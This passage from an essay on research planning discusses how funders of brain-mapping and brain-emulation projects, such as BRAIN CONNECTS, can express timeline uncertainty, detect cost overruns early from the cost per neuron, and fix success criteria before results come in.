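Two dates are better than one because they show how sure the planners are. If a team said there was a 50 per cent chance of a map by 2029 and a 90 per cent chance by 2034, a funder who needed it by 2031 could see the risk. Schons's margins of error show some of this uncertainty, although he does not attach probabilities to them.

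The funder could spot an overrun earliest from the cost per neuron. The 10-cubic-millimetre pilot should contain about 1.4 million neurons if it is typical of the whole brain. If the team proofread a random sample of them in the first year and each cost $5 instead of 43 cents, the funder would know that one mouse brain would cost $350 million before paying for the other four years. NIH similarly funded ten pilot projects for its cell atlas before the main grants.

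For emulation, the countable product could be the share of a fly's neurons whose activity a model predicts correctly in recordings the modellers had not seen. The team should choose the pass mark before building the model, because otherwise a lifelike video could count as success.

The rule on changed goals also has to cover goals that grow. BRAIN CONNECTS started as a programme to develop tools, but the BRAIN Initiative's *How a Cubic Millimeter of Brain Can Change Neuroscience* gives its aim as "a complete wiring diagram of the entire mouse brain". If the first grants end in 2028 with good tools but no map of the mouse brain, reviewers could call that result a success or a failure, depending on which goal they use.
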